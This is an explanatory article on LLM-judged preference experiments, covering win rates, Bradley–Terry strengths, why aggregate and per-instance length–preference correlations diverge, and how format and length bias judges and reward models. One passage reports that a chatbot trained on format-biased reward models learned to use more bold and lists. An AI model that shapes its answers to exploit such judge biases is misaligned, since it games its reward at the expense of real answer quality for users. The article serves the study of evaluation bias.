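# Output format as a confound in LLM-judged preference experiments, and why aggregate and per-instance correlations diverge

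## How a judged preference experiment works and what gets correlated

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had a language model answer tasks under six different instructions. The average length of the answers under each instruction had a correlation of 0.89 with a judging model's preference for that instruction. Across the sixty individual answers behind those averages, the correlation was 0.219.

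Both figures come from a judged preference experiment, a common way to compare the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many tasks people give these models, like explaining a concept or drafting a letter, have no answer key, and having people compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often have a second language model, the judge, compare the answers. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this has become a default tool, mainly because a judge model costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator. Researchers then treat the judge's choices as a measure of quality and look for properties of the answers that correlate with winning.

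### One small experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of three strategies gets the best answers from a model. Each strategy here is an instruction that she puts before the task: "answer directly", "use examples" or "solve step by step". She picks four tasks and has the model answer each task once under each strategy, which gives twelve responses. She has to use the same four tasks for all three strategies, since otherwise one strategy could look good only because its tasks were easier.

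The judge receives a task and two responses to it, and returns a verdict of A, B or tie. Three strategies make three pairs per task, so four tasks make twelve comparisons. The order of the responses can affect the verdict. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system in first position won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system in second position. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, but tested them on pairs of identical responses rather than different ones. The usual precaution is to run every comparison in both orders, which here takes 24 calls to the judge. If the two verdicts disagree, Soumik records a tie. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side.

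The judge compares each response with two others on the same task, so a response's score can be the share of those comparisons it wins. The table shows the length of each response in words, followed by its score, using invented results.

| Strategy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60; 0 | 40; 0.5 | 140; 0 | 160; 0.5 | 100; 0.25 |
| Use examples | 90; 0.5 | 130; 1 | 270; 0.5 | 230; 0 | 180; 0.50 |
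| Solve step by step | 100; 1 | 160; 0 | 340; 1 | 280; 1 | 220; 0.75 |

The average score in the last column is the strategy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. "Solve step by step" wins 6 of its 8 comparisons, or 75%.

Some experiments compare each response with a baseline instead of comparing all pairs. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the judge compares every answer with that of one fixed reference model. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model. This design needs fewer comparisons, since six strategies make fifteen pairs per task but only six comparisons with an outside baseline. The record is coarser, however, because each response gets a single verdict. Liu also used a baseline, and condensed the wins and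 losses further into a single weight per strategy.

### From wins to strengths

Win rates are easy to read but awkward to do arithmetic with, since they cannot go below 0 or above 1. Statisticians often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A win rate of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and 25% gives −1.10.

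The Bradley–Terry model builds on this scale. It assigns each competitor a strength *s*, and sets the log-odds that *i* beats *j* equal to the difference between their strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) fitted the model to people's choices between marketing ideas from different language models. The strongest language model had an estimated strength of 0.18 and the weakest −0.27. The difference is 0.45, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.45) = 0.61, so people should prefer the strongest model's idea to the weakest's about 61% of the time. Adding 10 to every strength would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between strengths.

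In practice the strengths come from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the data layout for a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. Each vote is a row with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and zeros elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model wins. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

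In the invented experiment, the strengths are −0.76 for "answer directly", 0 for "use examples" and 0.76 for "solve step by step". They imply that "solve step by step" beats "use examples" 68% of the time and "answer directly" 82% of the time. In the table, it beats each of them on three tasks out of four, or 75%. The implied rates differ from the observed ones because the model places all three strategies on a single scale.

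When every pair of strategies has been compared equally often, the smoothing makes little difference to the ranking. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a comparison by Liusie and colleagues in which plain win ratios and Bradley–Terry did almost equally well on complete data, while Bradley–Terry did slightly but consistently better when only some of the pairs were available. Under either method, a strategy's strength summarises one particular judge's choices. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* argues that comparison data alone cannot separate the quality of the answers from the judge's preference for how they are presented.

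### Three correlations from one table

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how near the points lie to a straight line. It equals the sum of the products of the paired deviations from each mean, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. For the three averages in the table, the lengths deviate from their mean by −66.7, 13.3 and 53.3 words, and the win rates by −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The products add up to 30 and the divisor is 30.6, so the correlation is 0.98.

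Spearman correlation, which Liu used, is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. On Task 2, the lengths rank 1, 2, 3 and the scores rank 2, 3, 1. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. For the three strategy averages, lengths and scores rank in the same order, so the correlation is 1.

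The same table yields three different correlations between length and preference, depending on which numbers go in.

| Correlation | What goes in | Points | Pearson value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The pairs in the "Average" column | 3 | 0.98 |
| Pooled per-instance | All pairs in the task columns, whatever their strategy | 12 | 0.29 |
| Within-strategy | The task pairs of one row at a time | 4 per row | 0.00, −0.49 and 0.37; mean −0.04 |

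These are three different quantities, and none is an estimate of another. The aggregate correlation measures whether strategies with longer answers on average also win more on average. The within-strategy correlation measures whether longer answers do better than shorter ones among responses to the same instruction, such as "solve step by step". The pooled correlation mixes the two. In the invented data, strategies with longer answers win more, but length hardly matters among responses to the same instruction.

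The pooled and within-strategy correlations are easy to confuse because both use single responses. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) distinguish them in *Ties Matter*, a paper on machine translation, where the competitors are translation systems. They call the aggregate version "system-level", the pooled version "no-grouping" and the within-strategy version "group-by-system". They also define "group-by-item", which correlates the competitors' scores on each task and then averages over tasks. For the data in the table, this gives 0.53, which differs from the other three correlations. Names vary between papers, so readers have to check the formula. For example, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) calls the group-by-item version "sample-level correlation", a phrase that could equally describe the pooled version.

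There is also more than one way to combine the rows. Deutsch and colleagues average the separate correlations. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, fit one line per group, all with the same slope, which gives a correlation of 0.03 on the invented data instead of −0.04. Averaging measurements before correlating them can also lower the correlation. In Bakdash and Marusich's own illustration, where the gap is in the opposite direction from Liu's, ten hypothetical people supply five measurements each, and the correlation is 0.96 within persons but only 0.13 across the ten personal averages.

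A within-strategy correlation also needs a preference score that varies from response to response. If an experiment keeps only one score per strategy, all of that strategy's responses have the same score, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

Correlations usually come with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real link and the test's other assumptions held. Three strategies can be ranked in six orders, and only one matches a given order exactly, so a perfect positive Spearman correlation would occur by chance with probability 1/6, or 0.17. The perfect agreement in the invented table is therefore weak evidence. Liu's 0.219 has a p-value of 0.093, meaning that unrelated data would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 9% of the time. It does not mean there is a 9% chance that length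 and preference are unrelated, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common misreading. The usual test also assumes independent observations, and Bakdash and Marusich warn that repeated measurements from the same source break that assumption. Sixty responses that share six strategies and ten tasks may break it too.

### What counts as format

Format means the surface properties of a response that can change while its content stays the same. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) count seven: length, emojis, bold type, exclamation marks, lists, links and an affirmative tone. Li and colleagues use four for their leaderboard: length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists.

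For most of these patterns, the definition can also be used as instructions for editing a response. Zhang and colleagues removed a pattern from responses that contained it, then had judges compare each edited response with the original, which differed in nothing else. If the pattern has no effect on a judge's choices, the judge should pick each version about half the time, but many judges favored one version.

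Length is harder to separate from content, because cutting a response from 300 words to 150 may also remove information. Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two. When they pasted together three copies of GPT-4's answer, which added length but no information, the result had a win rate below 50% against the original. When they asked the model for detailed answers instead, these beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information it adds. Soumik's results partly fit this conclusion. All five judges usually rated a complete answer above a truncated one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, but they disagreed about answers that had merely been expanded, and three of the five leaned towards the longer version.

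Length is partly a matter of format and partly a matter of content, in proportions that depend on the task and the judge. Li and colleagues point out that on a reasoning question, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Studies of format still include length because it is easy to count and judges often react to it, but a correlation between length and preference is not by itself evidence that a judge has been fooled.

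### Confounders and mediators

The meaning of such a correlation depends on what causes it. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so produces a correlation between them. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because of age. Older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but shoe size itself has no effect on reading.

A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. For example, a commuter who sets her alarm earlier gets to work on time because she catches an earlier train. Which train she catches is the mediator. The earlier alarm helps, but anyone who compared only mornings when she caught the same train would wrongly conclude that the alarm made no difference.

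In a judged experiment, length is often a mediator between strategy and verdict. For example, "solve step by step" lengthens the answer, and the judge may reward the length. Confounding can arise when a researcher studies another property of the strategies, such as how many sources their answers cite. Suppose the instructions that ask for sources also ask for thoroughness. The demand for thoroughness is a confounder if it increases the number of citations and, by lengthening the answer, raises the judge's score. Citations could then correlate with preference even if the judge ignored them. The lengths and scores might look the same in both cases. Telling a confounder from a mediator takes knowledge of the mechanisms involved, as *Common mistakes in biostatistics* notes of medical studies.

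## How strongly judges react to format

Format alone can change a judge's verdict, as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 when they removed formatting patterns from answers. They tested six patterns with 200 pairs each, using answers from seven small open models to questions from a public chatbot leaderboard.

They gave the pairs to GPT-4 Turbo, a common judge at the time, and to six open models of the kind developers use as reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half.

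| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
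| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

With 200 pairs, a model with no preference would usually score within 7 points of 50%. Most of the figures are well outside that range, some above it and some below. Skywork-Critic nearly always preferred the version with emojis, while FsfairX usually preferred the one without. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

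Such preferences can come from very little training data. Zhang and colleagues took a set of answer pairs in which one answer was labeled "preferred", deleted the examples that contained bold or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. The model chose bold versions 57.5% of the time and list versions 51%. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer used bold or a list. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for bold rose to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. A chatbot they trained with these reward models also began to use more bold and lists.

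### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested a whole layout instead of single patterns. Chatbots usually format their answers in markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type with symbols such as # and *. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions once in markdown and once in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could answer A, B or tie. The right verdict was always a tie because the content of the two versions was meant to be identical.

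The score in the next table is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It is 1 for a judge that always chooses markdown, −1 for one that always chooses prose and 0 for one that favors neither.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
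| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each topic has only ten questions, so each topic score is based on 20 verdicts and small differences mean little. GPT-4o's −0.15 for coding means that prose won only three more verdicts than markdown. The large differences are less likely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every maths verdict and showed no preference in creative writing. Its overall score of 0.68 therefore depends partly on the mix of topics, and a study with only maths tasks or only stories would have reported a very different score.

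### Whether readers share the preference

A judge that rewards headings and lists may simply be judging well, because they make an answer easier to scan. Soumik concedes that this may explain part of the preference in technical topics. If people shown the same pairs also prefer markdown 90% of the time, a judge that does so represents them correctly. The bias is only the amount by which the judge's rate exceeds the human rate.

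People seem to like some formatting. Zhang and colleagues looked at about 50,000 votes from the public leaderboard. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the answers people preferred and 31.7% of the answers that lost, and bold appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. Li and colleagues found a similar tendency when they ran a regression on leaderboard votes. When GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, lists appeared in 61.7% of the answers it preferred and 50.0% of those that lost, and bold appeared in 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually has a stronger preference for formatting than people do. The comparison is loose because people and GPT-4 judged different answers, and better models may also use more bold. Zhang and colleagues also say that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, although the answers people preferred contained slightly more of both.

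Soumik and a volunteer directly compared the two versions in 30 of the 50 markdown pairs. They saw each pair in random order and chose the version they would rather read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%.

| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown rate minus human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +33 points |
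| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | −3 points |

The last column understates Llama's preference for markdown because Llama called a tie in about a quarter of its verdicts, while the two people never did. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same as the human rate.

The human comparison uses only 30 pairs and two readers. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 points, so the human rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. At 70%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still exceed it by 27 points, but Llama's raw rate would exceed it by only 3. That margin doesn't account for how much other readers might differ from these two, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs, about what would be expected by chance. One of them had designed the study and knew what it was testing. The sample is also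 too small to give a separate human rate for each topic, which matters because the judges preferred markdown most strongly in maths and factual questions, where readers may also find it most useful. It seems fairly safe to say that the two Gemini models and Claude favoured markdown more than these two readers did, but how much readers in general like it remains open.

### A wider gap in fiction

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares a judge with more readers, on a task where taste matters more. It uses 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) and one from a model without that training. Forty pairs compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

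Seven students of English or psychology chose the better story in each pair. The judge was an ensemble of Llama and Qwen models that scored every story separately, from 1 to 5, on five qualities such as empathy and engagement. The story with the higher average score counted as the judge's choice.

| Pairing | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge favored it |
|---|---|---|
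| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) v. GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) v. GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 v. DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Even the reader who liked the reasoning models most chose them only 80% of the time. The two totals measure slightly different things, because one is a share of seven people's votes and the other is a share of one judge's verdicts. The judge's average lead for the reasoning models was 0.41 points on the five-point scale. A lead that small can still win every pair if it recurs in each one. Any two readers made the same overall choice only about 52% of the time, so there was no common human verdict for the judge to match.

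Surface style explains part of the judge's preference. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and engagement. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so the judge was reacting to something that people respond to as well. Sentence length hardly differed in the DeepSeek pairs, yet the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20, so something else must explain that preference. It may be a quality such as polish or emotional explicitness, which the study did not measure.

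The researchers had checked their judge beforehand on an older set of stories, where its scores correlated at 0.64 with average human ratings. Those stories included work by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were larger. A judge can pass such a test and still disagree with readers when the stories are close in quality.

### Judges released in 2026

Soumik ran the markdown tests in 2025, and developers have since released newer models. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested a very small change on three of them. The judges compared an answer in plain text with the same answer preceded by a markdown bullet, and chose the version more faithful to the source text. The table shows how often they chose the bulleted version.

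| Judge | English answers of 1–2 words | Turkish answers of 1–2 words | Turkish answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

If these figures reflect format alone, three current judges each react differently to the same bullet, and one reverses its preference as answers get longer. But Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order. A judge that rates them equally and breaks ties by always picking the same position would score 0% or 100% even if bullets had no effect on it, which could explain Gemini's result. The short Turkish answers also came from a faulty run that cut them off after a few words, so they differ from the long ones in more than length.

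Order may have affected earlier figures too. Ballı cites scores of 0.76 to 0.92 for Soumik's judges, but Soumik's current figures range from 0.10 to 0.76. The older figures probably predate a revision in which Soumik added the pairs in reverse order.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested padding and emotional tone, but not markdown. They used pairs of correct answers in which one answer was clearer than the other. They rewrote one answer and counted how many verdicts changed per 100, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the original prompt again, because some judges give different verdicts on identical prompts. In another part of the study, Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on about 9% of repeated prompts.

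| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Either answer in an emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 35 |

Padding the worse answer often made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it, but hardly affected the 2026 judges. When the better answer was padded, the 2026 judges often stopped choosing it, even though they were instructed to ignore length. The effect of padding has reversed in a few years, so a researcher who assumed that judges still reward it would correct in the wrong direction.

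Tone still has a large effect, but part of it may be legitimate, because an angry or cheerful rewrite can make an explanation less clear and the two original answers differed in clarity. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the rewrites differ in how much they damage the answer. Lukassen and colleagues note that testing this would require human judgments of the same pairs. The pattern also means that several judges can agree because they all react to the same surface cue.

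All these tests use answers that are correct or close in quality. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether format can also make judges prefer a wrong answer. They used 500 maths problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. A language model gave the wrong solution a professional layout, with typeset equations and step headings, and put the right one in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right solution in 97.6% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. Format therefore misled each judge in at most 9% of cases. The true share may be lower, because the experiment has no version without the formatting and some errors may be ordinary mistakes in maths. Format seems to have much more influence when the answers differ in little else, as in Soumik's pairs with identical content.

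### What debiasing did to accuracy

If judges react to format, better instructions might stop them. Soumik compared several ways of running a judge with a baseline that simply asks for a verdict:

- **Swap:** the judge sees the pair in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, along with its verdict.
- **Reasoning:** the judge writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict.
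- **Combined:** the judge uses the rubric and the reasoning together, in both orders.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels. The first number in each cell is for 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences. The second is for about 200 comparisons from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive.

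| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0; 83.5 | 66.7; 76.0 | 66.0; 84.0 | 66.2; 83.5 | 65.5; 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0; 74.0 | 58.8; 70.0 | 60.0; 74.0 | 65.2; 87.0 | 69.5; 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0; 73.4 | 66.5; 62.3 | 64.0; 71.9 | 65.4; 76.4 | 65.7; 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0; 66.5 | 68.0; 60.0 | 67.2; 58.5 | 66.0; 70.5 | 69.5; 53.5 |
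| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5; 80.0 | 68.2; 78.5 | 65.5; 82.0 | 65.5; 83.0 | 71.0; 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method clearly improved agreement for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains are significant under both of Soumik's statistical tests after correcting for 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning alone is significant under only one of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, no method changed agreement by more than 1.5 points, which is less than the 4 to 5 points Soumik estimates a sample of 400 can reliably detect.

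The swap helped a little on MT-Bench but lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, probably because it produces more ties. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so a tie is often the right verdict there, but it is always wrong in LLMBar because one answer is always better. Reasoning was the only method that lowered no judge's score on either benchmark.

Raising a judge's agreement with people did not necessarily reduce its bias towards markdown. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but its markdown score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60, but its agreement with people hardly changed. Reasoning also moved GPT-4o from near neutrality between short answers and padded versions of them, with a score of −0.04, to a preference for the padded versions, with a score of 0.26.

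Warning the judge did not help against formatting either. When Yin and colleagues told their three judges to beware of it, accuracy on the formatted maths solutions fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points for all three. Asking each judge to review its first verdict for bias raised accuracy to between 95.6% and 98.4%.

The size and direction of the effect depend on the judge and the task, so researchers have to measure it with their own judge, prompt and tasks rather than use a figure from another study. For example, they can give the judge a sample of their answers in two formats and in both orders. A weak preference takes many more pairs to detect than a strong one. For a judge that chooses each format about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 18 points with 30 pairs and 7 points with 200. Researchers also need several readers to judge the same pairs before they can call the result a bias.

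## How format inflates or hides a link between strategy and preference

A judge's preference for lists or longer answers distorts a comparison of strategies only if the strategies differ in format, as they often do. The instruction "Solve step by step" changes how the model works on a task, makes the answer longer and may turn it into a numbered list. If such answers win, the judge may have rewarded the reasoning, the format or both.

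### Two causal diagrams

When the experimenter assigns the strategy, the answers do not exist yet, so nothing about them can have influenced the choice. All the arrows start at the strategy:

- strategy → content → verdict
- strategy → format → verdict

Format is therefore strictly a mediator, but researchers often call it a confounder. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses both words for length, and Li and colleagues concede that the definition of a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The looser usage makes some sense because one instruction changes both the reasoning and the layout, while the conclusion is only about the reasoning.

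The diagram changes if the researcher asks about length instead of strategy. Suppose she finds that strategies with longer answers win more often, and wonders whether length is the reason. The strategy is now a common cause:

- length ← strategy → content → verdict

This makes the strategy a confounder. Length will correlate with winning if the strategies that lengthen answers also improve their content, even if length itself doesn't affect the judge's choice.

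Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, created such a correlation on purpose. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. A reward model gave lower scores to reviews with typos, so a comparison of average scores suggested that it penalised opening vowels. The apparent penalty grew as they added more typos. When they compared rewritten reviews with no typos in either group, the effect of the vowel was close to zero. They then used rewrites to test how length affects the scores of several leading reward models. The effects were much smaller than the averages had suggested, and the researchers conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

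The correlation can persist even when the source of the answers is held fixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question under the same judge, and accounted for which model had written each answer. Doubling an answer's length was still associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judge's ranking. Differences between models cannot explain this, but a longer answer from the same model may also contain more information.

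*Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) notes that the statistics look the same under either diagram, because in both cases the analyst adds a third variable and measures how much the original relationship changes. A researcher who assigned the strategies at least knows that they came before the format.

### How large the distortion is

Suppose that the judge's log-odds of preferring one answer to another depend on two differences between them:

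log-odds = *a* × quality difference + *b* × format difference

A researcher who ignores format will credit the whole sum to content. What she sees is therefore

apparent effect = content effect + (judge's weight on format × format difference between strategies)

Statisticians call the last term omitted-variable bias. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it for linear regression, where it depends on how strongly the omitted variable is related to the outcome and how much that variable differs across the groups. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) points out that the bias is zero if either factor is zero, because the two are multiplied. For example, a judge's preference for bold type adds no bias if both strategies use the same amount of bold type.

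Pairs with identical content give a rough estimate of how much weight the judge puts on format, since their quality difference is zero. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 in favor of expanded answers, which were about 2.8 times as long as the originals. Counting ties as half, that is a win rate of 72%, or log-odds of 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 for markdown is a win rate of 88%, or log-odds of 1.99. If quality and format add in log-odds, a strategy that produces plain prose would have to win 88% of its comparisons at equal format to win half the time against one that produces markdown, with Gemini as the judge.

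The invented examples below use a judge that gives quality a weight of 0.5 and format, here meaning length, a weight of 1.0. The last column shows a judge that penalizes long answers, giving length a weight of −1.0.

| | Quality difference | Format difference | Win rate at equal format | Judge likes length | Judge dislikes length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy X against a baseline | +0.4 | +0.8 | 55% | 73% | 35% |
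| Strategy Y against a baseline | +1.6 | −0.8 | 69% | 50% | 83% |

Format inflates the apparent advantage of strategy X. The strategy's log-odds of winning are 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.0, which gives a win rate of 73%. With format held equal, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the win rate to 55%, so four fifths of the apparent advantage in log-odds comes from length.

Format hides strategy Y's real advantage. Y's content is much better than the baseline's, but its answers are shorter, and the two effects cancel (0.5 × 1.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 0). The researcher sees a win rate of 50% and concludes that the strategy makes no difference. She would also rank X above Y, although Y is clearly ahead when format is equal.

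*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a medical case with the same structure. A contraceptive pill was suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. A study that only compared thrombosis cases between women who took the pill and women who didn't could miss the harm, because preventing pregnancy can offset it.

With a judge that dislikes length, X loses most of its comparisons even though its content is better than the baseline's. Two researchers with the same answers but different judges could therefore report opposite findings. Real judges differ in this way. On the pairs where Llama scored 0.44, Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. The −0.12 comes from only 50 pairs and could be chance, but the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested also disfavored padded answers.

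The formula also applies to correlations across many strategies, such as the one between citations and preference. Suppose each extra citation comes with 20 extra words, and each word adds 0.01 to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer. Each citation will then seem to add 0.2, even if the judge ignores citations. An answer with five more citations than the other answer would win 73% of the time.

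Averaging win rates over tasks can give a slightly different result from calculating the win rate at the average format difference. If strategy X's format difference is +1.6 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half, its win rates are 86% and 55%. These average 70%, but the average format difference would give 73%. Averaging can shrink an effect on the odds even when the effect is the same in every group. In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), a treatment multiplies the odds by 5 in each of two groups, but by only 4.1 when the groups are pooled. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), this kind of averaging pulls results towards no effect but never past it, so it can weaken a link but not reverse it.

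### A measured example

The same problem arose in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026), which changed a model's internal activity rather than its instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, Jisun found a direction (a pattern in that activity) linked to showing understanding of another person's feelings, and removed it while the model answered 50 prompts. For comparison, Jisun also removed random directions.

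GPT-4o rated how much understanding the answers showed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Removing the direction lowered the rating by 0.40 points and shortened the answers from an average of 100 words to 66. GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so the missing 34 words account for about 0.23 points, more than half of the apparent effect, and leave a drop of 0.17. When Jisun also compared answers to the same prompt, the drop was 0.13, which was within the margin of error of zero.

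Jisun also used a small classifier trained to rate empathy from 0 to 2. It scored longer answers slightly lower, so shortening the answers would tend to raise their scores. The raw drop was 0.20, and holding length fixed increased it to 0.29. Length seems to have hidden part of the drop, but the evidence is weak because the classifier's weight on length could easily have been zero, and the drop returned to 0.19 when the comparison was also within prompts. It is clearer that adjusting for length removed most of the drop on the judge but not the drop on the classifier.

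### Three questions a study may ask

Whether a researcher should control for format depends on what she wants to claim. She may want to claim that a strategy wins as people would use it, that it would still win if the formats were the same, or that its content is better.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "Adding this instruction raises the win rate with this judge." | The total effect: a comparison of the answers as they come |
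| "The judge rewards the reasoning as well as the layout." | The direct effect: a comparison at equal format |
| "This instruction makes the answers more accurate." | An answer key, working tests or expert readers |

The total effect includes every path from strategy to verdict. A randomised experiment measures it without any adjustment for format. Adjusting would be a mistake, because controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect the researcher wants to estimate (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020, *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*). A company choosing an instruction for its chatbot may care only about the total effect, since its users will see the layout too, but it still needs evidence that its judge reacts to layout as those users do.

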